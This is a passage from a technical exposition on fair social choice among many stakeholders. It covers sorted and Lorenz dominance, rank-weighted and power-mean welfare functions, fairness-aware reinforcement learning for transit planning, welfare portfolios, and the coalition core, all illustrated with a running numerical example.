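*Anonymity* here means that a policy stays equally good if two people swap utilities. In a population of two, policies that give utilities of (9, 2) and (2, 9) would tie. Sen's theorem in the previous section needs only a weaker condition, in which people swap their entire rankings of the policies. Unlike that condition, the stronger one requires comparing one person's 9 with another person's 9. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) calls the stronger condition too strong unless people's well-being is comparable, which we assume for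 now.

Anonymity and plain dominance together give *sorted dominance*. Sort each policy's utilities from the worst-off person to the best-off. P sorted-dominates Q if P's list is at least as high as Q's at every rank and higher at one or more. Economists call this the Suppes–Sen principle, after Sen and the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who wrote *Some formal models of grading principles*. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) defines P as at least as good as Q if we can reassign P's utilities among people so that nobody gets less than under Q. For a finite population the two definitions agree, because reassigning utilities doesn't change the sorted list, and raising someone's utility can't lower the list at any rank.

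In the running example, D gives 3 to the worst-off 5% of people, 4 to the next 50% and 8 to the other 45%. E gives 3 to the worst-off 80% and 8 to the rest. D gives at least as much as E at every rank, which rules out E. Switching from E to D lowers the 5% group from 8 to 3, but it also raises the 30% group from 3 to 8, which more than offsets the loss. No other pair of policies is comparable in this way, so A, B, C and D remain.

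### How often one sorted list beats another

Suppose n people's utilities under P and Q are all independent draws from the same continuous distribution. If we list all 2n utilities from highest to lowest and label each one P or Q, every order of the labels is equally likely. P sorted-dominates Q exactly when the Qs never outnumber the Ps at any point down the list. The probability of this equals the probability that a given candidate in a tied election is never behind when the votes are counted in random order, which is a version of the ballot problem.

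To solve it, count the orders in which Q does get ahead. In each of them, find the first point where Q leads by one and switch every label after it. The new list has n + 1 Qs and n − 1 Ps. Every list with those numbers has a point where Q first leads, so switching the later labels back recovers exactly one original order. The share of orders in which Q gets ahead is therefore

$$\binom{2n}{n+1}\Big/\binom{2n}{n} = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

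P sorted-dominates Q in the remaining 1/(n + 1) of cases, so the chance that either policy sorted-dominates the other is 2/(n + 1). For plain dominance, the chance is $2^{1-n}$. With 20 people, these chances are 9.5% and 0.0002%, and among 1,000 random candidates, about 48 others sorted-dominate the average candidate.

With a million people, 2/(n + 1) is also only 0.0002%, but the two sorted lists are almost identical. Nearly the same share of people reach any given level of utility under both policies, and small random differences determine which list is ahead at each rank. If it doesn't matter who gets what, it makes little difference which policy we choose.

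Real policies usually produce different distributions of utility. P sorted-dominates Q if, for every level of utility, at least as many people reach it under P as under Q, and for some level more people do. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Chance matters less as the population grows, so the probability that P sorted-dominates Q approaches 1 if P's distribution is clearly better at every level, including the extremes, and approaches 0 if the distributions cross. The distributions for A and C cross, because more people get at least 10 under A but more people get at least 5 under C.

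In the earlier model with equal shares of quality and private taste, every policy has the same bell-shaped distribution, shifted up or down by its quality. By a rough calculation, sorted dominance can rank about 80% of policy pairs in this model for a million people, compared with about 0.0002% for plain dominance. It fails mainly when two policies are close in quality and their order reverses among the few happiest or unhappiest people.

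If two distributions cross, we can still measure how far they are from dominance. *Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order* (del Barrio and Cuesta-Albertos, 2018) studies measures of this, including Galton's rank statistic, which is the share of ranks at which one sorted list is below the other. B is below C for the worst-off 20% of people and above it for everyone else, so the statistic is 20%. It ignores the size of the gaps. B leads by 1 at the top, while C leads by 3 for the worst-off 5% and by 2 for the next 15%.

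### Rewarding transfers to the worse-off

Sorted dominance doesn't rank an equal distribution against an unequal one with the same total. Under the *transfer principle*, also called the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. For example, moving 3 units turns (8, 0) into (5, 3), which the principle ranks higher.

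*Lorenz dominance* combines this principle with sorted dominance. For each policy, we sort the utilities from lowest to highest and keep a running total. P Lorenz-dominates Q if P's running total is at least as high at every rank and higher at one or more. Then we can always get from Q to P by transferring utility to worse-off people, swapping names and raising some people's utilities. Lorenz dominance removes every policy that sorted dominance removes.

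The table shows the running totals for the example, in thousands of units of utility.

| Policy | Worst-off 5% | Worst-off 20% | Worst-off 55% | Worst-off 80% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 350 | 2,050 | 4,550 | 6,550 |
| B | 100 | 700 | 3,150 | 4,900 | 6,300 |
| C | 250 | 1,150 | 3,250 | 4,750 | 5,950 |
| D | 150 | 750 | 2,150 | 4,150 | 5,750 |
| E | 150 | 600 | 1,650 | 2,400 | 4,000 |

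C is ahead of D in every column, so it rules D out. A, B and C remain. A has the highest total, C is best for the worst-off 5%, and B is ahead of C from the 80% column onwards and ahead of A in every column except the last. Allowing lotteries doesn't rule out any of the three.

A lottery's ranking can depend on whether we sort the groups' expected utilities or their final ones. Suppose one policy is worth (8, 0) to two equal groups and another is worth (0, 8). A fair coin toss between them has an expected value of (4, 4), which Lorenz-dominates both, but one group will still end up with 0. Someone who cares more about final outcomes than equal chances should sort the utilities after the toss, and then the lottery is no better than either policy.

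Lorenz dominance is most powerful when policies divide a fixed total. In the earlier rationing problem, all 670 ways of sharing 18 power lines among four districts were efficient. These reduce to 43 patterns if we ignore which district gets which share. Sorted dominance can't remove any of the 43 because they all have the same total, but Lorenz dominance removes all except the one in which two districts get five lines and two get four.

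### Choosing a degree of strictness

Some decision-makers may want a criterion that is stricter than sorted dominance but less strict than Lorenz dominance. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, propose one with an adjustable setting λ between 0 and 1. Let σ(v) be the sorted version of utility vector v and L(v) its running totals. One vector *λ-Lorenz-dominates* another if it has the higher value, in the sense of plain dominance, of

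$$\lambda\,\sigma(v) + (1-\lambda)\,L(v).$$

Setting λ to 1 gives sorted dominance, and setting it to 0 gives Lorenz dominance. Michailidis and colleagues prove that lowering λ can only remove policies from the surviving set. The surviving sets are therefore nested, and the Lorenz front lies inside all the others, while the Pareto frontier contains them all.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that λ-Lorenz dominance always implies Lorenz dominance. If it didn't, there would be a first rank where the dominating vector's running total was lower. Its utility at that rank would then have to be lower too, which would make the combined value lower and contradict the assumption. The second step uses the fact that for any smaller setting μ, we can write

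$$\mu\sigma + (1-\mu)L = \frac{\mu}{\lambda}\bigl[\lambda\sigma + (1-\lambda)L\bigr] + \Bigl(1-\frac{\mu}{\lambda}\Bigr)L.$$

The dominating vector is at least as high on both terms on the right, so it also dominates at μ.

The effect of λ depends on the number of stakeholders. A running total over a million people is much larger than any one person's utility, so it outweighs the sorted term unless λ is very close to 1. In the running example, C removes D for every λ up to about 0.99999 if we treat the population as a million individuals, but only up to about 0.67 if we treat it as 20 equal blocks. Dividing each running total by the number of people it covers would remove this dependence without affecting the proof, and the limit would then be about 0.09 in both cases.

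### Training policies with Lorenz dominance

Michailidis and colleagues also built a learning algorithm around the criterion. It adapts an existing method called a *Pareto conditioned network* (PCN), in which a single neural network can carry out many policies. The network's inputs are the current state, the number of steps left and a target utility for each objective, and its output is a probability for each action. Training repeats the following steps:

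1. Pick a good result from a store of past runs and raise its utilities by a random amount to get a new target.
2. Run the network with that target and record what it achieves.
3. Discard the runs in the store that are furthest from the best results so far, with a penalty for runs that are too similar to others.
4. Train the network to repeat the actions in the remaining runs, using the utilities each run actually achieved as its target.

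In the new version, a *Lorenz conditioned network* (LCN), the best results are those that no other stored result Lorenz-dominates. Two variants use a single reference point instead. LCN-Redist takes the stored result with the highest total and divides that total equally among the objectives, while LCN-Mean averages all the results on the Lorenz front.

In the main experiments, an algorithm planned a new transport line in Xi'an, China, and another in Amsterdam. Each city's map is a grid, with 841 cells for Xi'an and 1,645 for Amsterdam, and the algorithm extends the line one cell at a time in any of eight directions. Michailidis and colleagues sorted the cells into two to ten equal groups by average house price. Each group's utility is the share of its travel demand that the line satisfies. Demand in Xi'an came from a month of location data from 25 million mobile phones. The researchers estimated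 demand in Amsterdam from a general formula for human mobility.

The experiments compared LCN with PCN and with GPI-LS, a method that learns policies for many different weightings of the objectives. Each algorithm trained for at most 30,000 steps, and the results are averages over five runs. *Hypervolume* measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the learned policies dominate, without favouring equality. *Sen welfare* is the total utility multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (maximal inequality). The table shows normalised scores, where higher is better.

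| Number of groups | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an, hypervolume: PCN | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Xi'an, hypervolume: LCN | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Xi'an, Sen welfare: PCN | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Xi'an, Sen welfare: LCN | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Amsterdam, Sen welfare: PCN | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Amsterdam, Sen welfare: LCN | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

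LCN had higher Sen welfare than PCN in both cities for every number of groups. This is unsurprising, because Sen welfare depends on the Gini coefficient, which comes from the same running totals that LCN uses to select policies. The hypervolume scores are stronger evidence for LCN. In Xi'an, PCN scored higher with up to four groups, but LCN scored higher with five, even though LCN searched only for fair policies.

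Michailidis and colleagues attribute this to the number of policies each network has to learn. In Xi'an, PCN's final set grew from fewer than ten policies with two or three groups to more than 60 policies with ten groups. LCN's set stayed below ten policies throughout. The store held only 50 to 100 past runs, so PCN may also have been running out of space.

GPI-LS scored at most 0.26 for Sen welfare in Xi'an, but the 30,000-step limit put it at a disadvantage, since its developers had trained it for more than 200,000 steps on their larger problems. The researchers stopped testing it beyond six groups because it had become too slow.

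The reference points had mixed effects. With ten groups in Amsterdam, LCN-Mean raised Sen welfare from 0.62 to 0.82, but LCN-Redist lowered it to 0.38. In Xi'an, with more than six groups, LCN-Redist's set of policies grew almost as large as PCN's. In another test, raising λ towards 1 gave a wider range of policies but lower Sen welfare.

Even with Lorenz dominance, the policies distributed benefits unequally. With ten groups in Amsterdam, LCN's Gini coefficient was 0.57, compared with 0.74 for PCN. Ten groups is also far fewer than a million stakeholders.

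### When many policies survive

If one policy has a higher total than every other, it always stays on the Lorenz front, because no other policy can match its last running total. In an example from Michailidis and colleagues, (8, 0) stays on the front alongside (3, 4), since their running totals are (0, 8) and (3, 7). In the running example, A stays on the front for the same reason, and it would do so even if it gave the 5% group nothing.

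The size of the Lorenz front depends on how much helping the worse-off reduces total utility. Michailidis and colleagues retell an example from *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013). With ten steps, the example amounts to a system that gives 1 unit of utility to one of two people, then 2 units, then 4, and so on up to 512, choosing the recipient each time. This produces 1,024 different utility vectors, all Pareto-optimal because each adds up to 1,023. Only (511, 512) and (512, 511) are on the Lorenz front.

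A small change to the example keeps all 1,024 policies. Suppose the second person starts with 1,024 units and, at each step that favours them, gets twice what the first person would have got. The second person is then always better off, so if the first ends up with x units, the running totals are x and 3,070 − x. Each extra unit for the first person lowers the overall total by one, so no policy Lorenz-dominates another. Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge that Lorenz fronts, like Pareto frontiers, can in theory grow exponentially.

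Suppose policies are drawn at random, all with the same total and with every way of dividing it equally likely. *Generic aspects of the resource theory of quantum coherence* (2020), a physics paper that uses the same ordering, proved that the probability of one policy Lorenz-dominating another falls to zero as the number of people grows. The proof uses only the running totals of the worst-off, since even these are unlikely to be higher under the same policy at every rank.

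It is still unclear how fast the probability falls. Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues (2024), in *Relative volume of comparable pairs under semigroup majorization*, quote an upper limit of $C(\log n/n)^{1/16}$, where C is an unknown constant. For a million people this is about half of C, so the limit is not very informative. They also proved that, with enough people, the share of the total that goes to the k best-off is almost equal under both policies, for every k. So, as with sorted dominance, many of the policies that Lorenz dominance can't rank may differ very little.

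A perfectly equal policy would Lorenz-dominate every other policy with the same total, but random sampling is very unlikely to find anything close to one. Bisi, Cunden and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme value statistics for majorisation partial orders*, studied the least equal distribution that is still at least as equal as every candidate on a random list. They proved that this distribution approaches perfect equality, to within a vanishing fraction of each person's share, only if the number of candidates grows faster than exponentially with the number of people. So a search for a fair policy has to aim for fairness from the start.

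### Whether people's utilities are comparable

Sorting makes sense only if one person's score of 8 means as much as another's. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, explain that someone has to choose comparable numbers before applying such a rule, and that others may reasonably disagree with the choice. The numbers could measure satisfaction, life expectancy or the opportunities open to a person. The transport experiments used the share of travel demand satisfied, which is easy to measure, but using it requires assuming that the same percentage is equally valuable to every group.

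Sorted dominance depends on how each group's utilities are scaled. If we double the 5% group's utilities in the running example, E gives that group 16, more than anyone gets under D, so D no longer sorted-dominates E. Lorenz dominance still removes E because E's total remains low.

Halving the group's utilities brings E back even under Lorenz dominance. The group now gets only 2.5 from C and less from A, B and D, while nobody gets less than 3 from E. Counting the group's gains and losses as half as large makes its favourite policy, E, harder to eliminate, because the group now appears worst off under every other policy. Anyone using these criteria should therefore repeat the comparison with several plausible scales and check which policies remain each time.

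### When some people have more at stake

Although anonymity looks unfair when a decision affects some people far more than others, it accounts for this difference if utilities measure it on a common scale. An hour without power is an inconvenience for most households but could kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home. On a common scale, the ventilator user's utility for a power cut is far lower than anyone else's. But if everyone rates policies from 1 to 10, the ventilator user's 1 counts the same as the 1 of someone who would miss a television programme.

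Even perfectly comparable utilities leave out some reasons for treating people differently. A hospital may have a contract that guarantees its supply, or one district may have paid for the reserve that another wants to use. Anonymity also leaves out what people could get without an agreement. If the 5% group could count on 4 without one, it would reject D, which gives it 3, yet D would still sorted-dominate E. Sorting people's gains over the disagreement point would avoid this problem.

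We can also give people different weights by letting one person count as several in the sorted list. Bachmann and colleagues expect these weights to vary from one decision to the next. In the running example, D sorted-dominates E unless each member of the 5% group counts as more than six people. Lorenz dominance removes E unless each member counts as more than 14. The case against E is therefore much less sensitive to these weights than to the scale of the group's utilities.

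If some people's needs should always come first, we can drop anonymity and compare running totals in a fixed order of priority. This favors transfers to people higher on the list, whether or not they are worse off. Cunden and colleagues proved that if two random policies have equal totals, the first never falls behind at any point on the list with probability exactly 1/n. To see why, we can arrange the people in a circle and start the count at each of them in turn. Exactly one of the n starting points keeps the first policy from ever falling behind, and each is equally likely to be the top of the list.

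A fixed order can protect a small group, but it may also keep policies that sorting would rule out. If the order in the running example is the 5% group, then the 15%, 30% and 50% groups, all five policies remain. E is best for the 5% group, D has the highest total for the three smaller groups together, and A has the highest overall total. Only E gives the 5% group as much as C does, but E has a lower overall total than C. Only A has an overall total as high as B's, but A gives the 5% group less than B does.

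## Ranking policies by a single number

Every kind of dominance leaves some pairs of policies unranked. A formula that turns each utility vector into one number ranks every pair, so it almost always produces a single winner, even if 999 of 1,000 candidates are Pareto-optimal. If raising anyone's utility raises the number, the winner is Pareto-optimal.

Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, restate a theorem about when a ranking must take this form. The ranking has to be complete and transitive. It must place P above Q if everyone prefers P, must compare two policies using only people's utilities for those two, and must not jump when utilities change slightly. With at least three policies, any such ranking is equivalent to scoring each utility vector with a continuous function. The theorem doesn't determine which function, and in the running example the choice matters:

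| Policy | Average | Nash welfare (geometric mean) | Gini weights | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **6.55** | 5.32 | 4.68 | 1 |
| B | 6.30 | **6.05** | 5.73 | 2 |
| C | 5.95 | 5.95 | **5.90** | **5** |
| D | 5.75 | 5.39 | 4.71 | 3 |
| E | 4.00 | 3.65 | 3.20 | 3 |

Three of the five policies win under at least one formula, so people who disagreed about policies can now disagree about formulas.

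A formula also picks a winner when the candidates are almost equally good, as random policies are for a million people with independent utilities.

### Weights that depend on rank

An *ordered weighted average* sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies each by a weight that depends only on its rank, and adds up the results. Equal weights give the plain average, and all the weight on the lowest utility gives the minimum. If the weights never increase from one rank to the next, economists call the formula a *generalized Gini welfare function*.

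Weights that fall with rank respect Lorenz dominance, the comparison of running totals from the previous section. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, show this by rewriting the formula. Let $x_{(i)}$ be the i-th lowest utility, $w_i$ its weight and $X_k$ the total of the k lowest utilities. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,x_{(i)} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (w_k - w_{k+1})\,X_k, \qquad w_{n+1} = 0.$$

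If the weights are positive and strictly falling, every multiplier on the right is positive, so a policy with higher running totals gets a higher score. C therefore scores higher than D under any such weights. If a weight were higher than the one before it, a multiplier would be negative, and a lower running total could raise the score.

Policies that Lorenz dominance can't rank may win under different weights. C wins if only the worst-off 20% count, B wins with an average of 6.1 if only the worst-off 80% count, and A wins if everyone counts equally. Do and Usunier prove that when lotteries are available, every policy on the Lorenz front is best for some set of weights.

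The standard Gini weights fall in equal steps, from n for the worst-off person to 1 for the best-off. When they are scaled to add up to 1, the score in a large population equals the average utility multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. This is the Sen welfare from the transport experiments, divided by the number of people. C has a Gini coefficient of only 0.008, so its score is almost the same as its average, while A's coefficient of 0.285 gives it a score of 4.68, well below its average of 6.55.

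Minimising the Gini coefficient alone would be a mistake. A policy worth 2 to everyone has a coefficient of zero and would rank above C, which is worth at least 5 to everyone. Hall and colleagues point out that several other inequality measures have the same flaw.

Weights designed for a small group can have a very different effect in a large one. If each person has half the weight of the next worse-off person, the ten worst-off people have 99.9% of the total weight, whether the population is 20 or a million.

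Rank weights can also make a decision depend on people it doesn't affect. Suppose one policy gives Ann and Ben utilities of 1 and 9, another gives them 4 each, and a third person's utility is the same under both. With Gini weights of 3, 2 and 1, the equal policy wins by 12 to 11 if the third person has 0, but loses by 30 to 31 if the third person has 10.

### Power means

Power means avoid this dependence, except at the extreme where they become the minimum. For positive utilities, the power mean with parameter p is

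$$M_p(x) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting p to 1 gives the plain average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. With p above 1, unequal outcomes would score higher than equal ones with the same average, so we consider only values up to 1.

The parameter p determines how much more a small gain counts for someone badly off. A small gain for a person at 2 counts as much as the same gain for a person at 10 if p is 1, five times as much if p is 0, and 25 times as much if p is −1. In the running example, A ranks first when p is above about 0.72, B when p is between −0.3 and 0.72, and C when p is below −0.3. D and E never rank first, because C Lorenz-dominates both.

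*Nash welfare* is the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. Taking the n-th root or the logarithm of the product doesn't change the ranking, so maximising Nash welfare is the same as maximising the geometric mean of the gains or the sum of their logarithms. The disagreement point in the example is 0 for everyone, so the gains equal the utilities.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) argues for this family from axioms. Standard conditions imply that a formula must be built from a sum of powers or logarithms. The formula must be a power mean if we also require that multiplying all utilities by a constant multiplies the result by the same constant, and that the result is 1 when everyone's utility is 1. The transfer principle favours the formulas with p no higher than 1.

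The minimum gives C and the policy worth (5, 5, 6, 5) the same score of 5, although C dominates that policy. The *leximin* rule breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third-worst-off, and so on. Endriss (2010) explains in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that no single number can represent leximin exactly, but that ordered weighted averages with very steeply falling weights approximate it.

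### What each formula assumes about utilities

Hall and colleagues work out which formulas make sense for different assumptions about comparing people:

| Formula | What we must be able to compare between people |
|---|---|
| Plain average | The sizes of their gains and losses |
| Minimum | Who is worse off |
| Gini weights | Both |
| Nash welfare | Nothing, but we need a disagreement point |

The table simplifies the case for the minimum. If we know only who is worse off than whom, we could also rank policies by the median person's utility. Hall and colleagues get the minimum by also requiring that transfers to worse-off people never make things worse. If we can't compare different people's utilities and have no disagreement point, the only formulas left rank policies by one person's utility alone.

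They illustrate the choice with solar producers who can generate more power than the grid can accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two producers can supply 10 and 2 units, but the grid can take only 6. Ranking by the average means minimising the total cut, which allows any split that uses all 6 units. Ranking by the minimum means minimising the largest cut, which shuts the small producer down completely, since even then the large one loses 4 units. Maximising Nash welfare, with a total shutdown as the disagreement point, means taking 4 units from the large producer and 2 from the small one, which loses nothing.

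Rescaling one group's utilities can change which policy has the highest average. If we multiply the 5% group's utilities by 5 in the running example, C has the highest average, and if we multiply them by 20, E does. B still has the highest Nash welfare, because rescaling multiplies every policy's product by the same factor. Endriss describes rankings that treat people alike, respect unanimous preferences and the transfer principle, and ignore people whose utility doesn't change. Under mild technical conditions, Nash welfare is the only such ranking that is also unaffected by individual rescaling, and the plain average is the only one unaffected by adding a different constant to each person's utilities.

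So stakeholders can't gain influence over Nash welfare by exaggerating all their utilities in the same proportion, but they can by exaggerating selectively. If the 5% group said B was worth 1 to it instead of 2, C would have the highest Nash welfare.

Nash welfare also depends on the disagreement point. If the 5% group would get a utility of 1 without an agreement, C would beat B by 5.88 to 5.84, and A would score zero because the group would gain nothing from it. In a population of a million, cutting one person's gain from 1 to 0.001 lowers the geometric mean by only 0.0007%, but cutting it to exactly zero reduces the whole product to zero. A tiny difference in utility can therefore determine whether one person has almost no effect on a policy's score or a veto over it.

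A common response to incomparable scales is to rescale everyone's utilities so that their worst policy is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. In the running example, B then has the highest average. But adding a policy worth (3, 0, 2, 1), which all five original policies dominate, changes the winner from B to A. The new policy stretches the 30% group's range, which makes the group's preference for B over A count for less. Hall and colleagues give a similar example and warn that such rules invite manipulation, because someone can change the result by adding an option nobody wants.

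### Optimising rank-weighted averages for many people

Scoring one policy with an ordered weighted average requires only sorting the utilities, which is quick even for a million people. Finding the best policy among infinitely many is harder, because people's ranks change as the policy changes.

If utilities are linear in the policy, as they are in occupancy measures, we can turn the problem into a linear program. The total of the k lowest utilities equals

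$$\max_t \left[\,k\,t - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\; t - x_i)\right],$$

where the best threshold t is the k-th lowest utility. This needs one extra variable for the threshold and one for each person's shortfall below it. A formula that uses only a few running totals remains manageable, but the full Gini weights use all of them. For a million people, the program would then have about a trillion extra variables.

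*A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (2022) applies the linear form to costs instead of utilities and infers the weights from solutions that a decision-maker chose in the past.

Subgradient methods avoid solving the large program. They sort people, give each person the weight for their current rank, change the policy to increase the weighted sum, and sort again. When two people swap ranks, their weights jump, so the search can get stuck.

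Do and Usunier smooth out these jumps by giving people with similar utilities similar weights. Calculating the smoothed weights for n people takes about n log n operations, mostly for sorting. They tested the method on recommending music to about 2,000 users from 2,500 artists, and films to 15,000 users from 15,000 films. Here, a policy gives each user a randomised ranking. According to *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021), a naive formulation needs a parameter for every combination of user, item and position, which would be 3.4 trillion for the films.

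On the music data, only the smoothed method reached the best score; the unsmoothed one stopped improving before that. On the film data, both reached it, but the unsmoothed method was slower. The smoothed method still needed 50,000 iterations on the film data, compared with 5,000 for simpler formulas that don't require sorting.

The method achieved better trade-offs between users' utility and equal exposure for artists or films than its competitors did, including when only the worst-off quarter or half of users counted. This is expected because the tests measured exactly what the method optimised. The tests also treated estimated preferences as correct.

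With still larger populations, even one pass through everyone's utilities per step takes a lot of computation. Sampling people takes less, but sorting a small sample gives biased results. For instance, if the sample misses the 5% group, C's minimum appears to be 6 instead of 5.

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they give extra weight to a model's largest errors. *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (2022) measures this bias and proposes a method that, at each step, evaluates only a fixed number of data points and uses about log n elementary operations to keep the ranks up to date. *SOREL* (2024) gives another sampling method that converges at a nearly optimal rate.

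In one special case, the choice of formula makes no difference. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, consider interchangeable participants, such as taxi drivers with identical cars and the same chances at the start. Shuffling the drivers' names at random before using a policy gives every driver an expected income equal to the average under the original policy. The shuffled policy scores at least as high as the original under generalized Gini functions, power means with p up to 1 and the minimum, so it is enough to maximise the average with a policy that ignores names.

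This also reduces the computation, because the system needs to track only how many taxis are in each situation, not which ones. Tu and colleagues applied the approach to simulated New York fleets of 60 to 300 taxis. The result covers expected incomes, so a driver can still have a bad year. It doesn't apply to the running example, where the groups want different things.

### A short list instead of one formula

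If people can't agree on a formula, they can look for a small set of policies that includes a good one for every plausible formula. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of policies an *α-approximate portfolio* if, for every power mean with p up to 1, it contains a policy that achieves at least a share α of the best possible score. In the running example, C alone is a portfolio with α = 0.9, because its weakest result, for the plain average, is 91% of A's score. If the portfolio contains both A and C, the better of the two achieves at least 96% of the best possible score for every such p.

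The algorithm works through the values of p from low to high:

1. Start at $p_0 = -\ln n / \ln(1/\alpha)$, which is low enough that the best policy there is also good enough for every lower p, including the minimum. For a million people and α = 0.9, this is about −131.
2. Find the best policy for the current p and add it to the list.
3. Search for a higher p up to which this policy still achieves at least a share α of the best score. The search repeatedly halves the interval between the current p and 1.
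4. Move to that p and repeat from step 2, until the list covers everything up to 1.

The list stays short because a policy's power mean can only rise as p increases. Suppose the highest possible reward is κ times the lowest. Then the best achievable score can rise by at most a factor of κ between the lowest p and 1. Each new policy except possibly the last requires a rise of at least $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so the number of policies is at most about

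$$1 + \frac{2\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

With rewards between 1 and 10 and α = 0.9, that is about 45 policies, whether there are four stakeholders or a million. The general limit for an approximate Pareto frontier with a 10% error was 3.8 trillion policies for ten stakeholders.

The number of optimisations also grows extremely slowly with the number of stakeholders, roughly like the logarithm of the logarithm of that number. However, Kim and colleagues assume that each optimisation finds the best policy for its p, which may take a lot of computation when there are many stakeholders.

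They tested the algorithm in three settings:

- In a simulated taxi service, one driver chose between passengers on four routes.
- In a simulated natural disaster, an agency divided aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods. The candidates were 10,000 policies built from priorities such as helping the poorest or the most populous clusters first.
- In a health programme run by the Indian charity ARMMAN, staff decided which of 2,100 participants to telephone over 12 weeks. The candidates were 200 policies, each trained to favour different groups.

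The table shows the share of the best score that each list achieved for its worst p, with the number of optimisations in brackets.

| Policies on the list | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 (2) | 0.924 (2) | 0.66 (17) |
| 2 | 0.904 (9) | 0.982 (7) | 0.61 (30) |
| 3 | 0.937 (19) | 0.982 (15) | 0.97 (44) |
| 5 | 1.000 (62) | 0.994 (30) | – |
| 10 | – | – | 0.99 (144) |

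In the health programme, a single policy came within 8% of the best score for every p, so there was little reason to argue about which power mean to use. In the disaster simulation, two policies were enough to come within 10%. Choosing the same number of policies at random did much worse, reaching only 0.568 of the best score with two disaster policies. Choosing values of p at random and optimising for each did nearly as well as the selected pair in the disaster simulation, at 0.890, but reached only 0.65 with three taxi policies.

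These results are measured against the best policy in a fixed set of candidates, and a wider search might have found a better one. The guarantee can also fail if the optimisation is imperfect. A list of eight taxi policies that was supposed to achieve 0.9 achieved only 0.87, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training.

They also propose a method that needs less computation and uses a fixed number of optimisations. It starts with a very low p and p = 1, then repeatedly tries the midpoint of the interval where the current list seems weakest. With ten optimisations it achieved 0.92 in the taxi setting, while the main algorithm needed 144 to achieve 0.99. In the disaster setting it stopped improving at 0.921 after two policies.

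A good score doesn't guarantee that a small group is well served. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of a million get 1 under one policy and 5 under another, and everyone else is indifferent. The first policy's geometric mean is only 0.2% lower, so a portfolio can easily include it and leave out the second. Because the portfolio also covers the minimum, at least one of its policies must serve the worst-off well, but the people choosing from it may pick another.

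The list also covers only power means. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023), in *Balancing Notions of Equity*, studied portfolios for all ordered weighted averages of costs in which the weights fall from the largest cost to the smallest. When identical jobs are shared among machines of different speeds, the number of solutions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. But they also constructed problems where it grows almost as fast as a fixed power of the number of people, even if the list may miss the best score by a factor that grows with the logarithm of that number. So there may be no short list that covers every reasonable set of rank weights, and someone would have to narrow down the weights first.

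## Testing a policy against coalitions

A group that does badly under the plain average or Nash welfare can reasonably question the choice of formula. Another approach starts from such complaints and rejects any policy that gives some group less than its size justifies.

A coalition that makes up a share s of the population *blocks* a policy if some alternative, with its utilities multiplied by s, is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. The *core* is the set of policies that no coalition blocks. Every policy in the core is Pareto-optimal, because when the coalition is the whole population, s is 1 and blocking is the same as Pareto dominance. In a population of n people, every policy in the core also gives each person at least 1/n of the utility they would get from their favourite policy, because one person counts as a coalition with s = 1/n.

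Without the factor s, anyone whose favourite policy lost could block the winner. We can think of s as the coalition's chance of winning a lottery to choose the policy for everyone, with a utility of zero if it loses. A coalition of 10% can therefore block a policy only if some alternative gives every member at least ten times as much utility.

### Which policies survive

Suppose 60% of people want option L and 40% want option R. Each option is worth 1 to the people who want it and 0 to the rest. A lottery that picks L with probability p is worth p to the majority and 1 − p to the minority, so every lottery is Pareto-optimal.

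The majority blocks any lottery with p below 0.6, because 0.6 times its utility from L is 0.6. The minority blocks any lottery with p above 0.6, because that lottery gives it less than the 0.4 it can claim. A coalition with members from both sides can't block the 60/40 lottery, since the two sides' utilities add up to 1 and multiplying them by s can't raise that total. The core therefore contains only the 60/40 lottery, whereas maximising the average would choose L every time and maximising the minimum would choose a 50/50 lottery.

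In the running example, the three smaller groups make up half the population and block A by proposing D. D is worth (8, 8, 3) to them, and half of that is (4, 4, 1.5), which is at least as much as the (4, 2, 1) they get from A for every group and more for two of them. The 50% group blocks D and E by proposing A, which is worth 10 to it. Half of that is 5, more than the 4 it gets from D or the 3 it gets from E. B and C are in the core, even if coalitions can propose lotteries. We need to check only 15 coalitions to confirm this, because a coalition that includes part of a group gets stronger when the rest of the group joins.

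Policy A fails only narrowly. If the 30% group valued D at 7.9 instead of 8, no coalition would block A, even though A gives the 5% group a utility of only 1. On its own, the 5% group can claim only 0.4, which is 5% of its best utility, and every policy gives it more than that.
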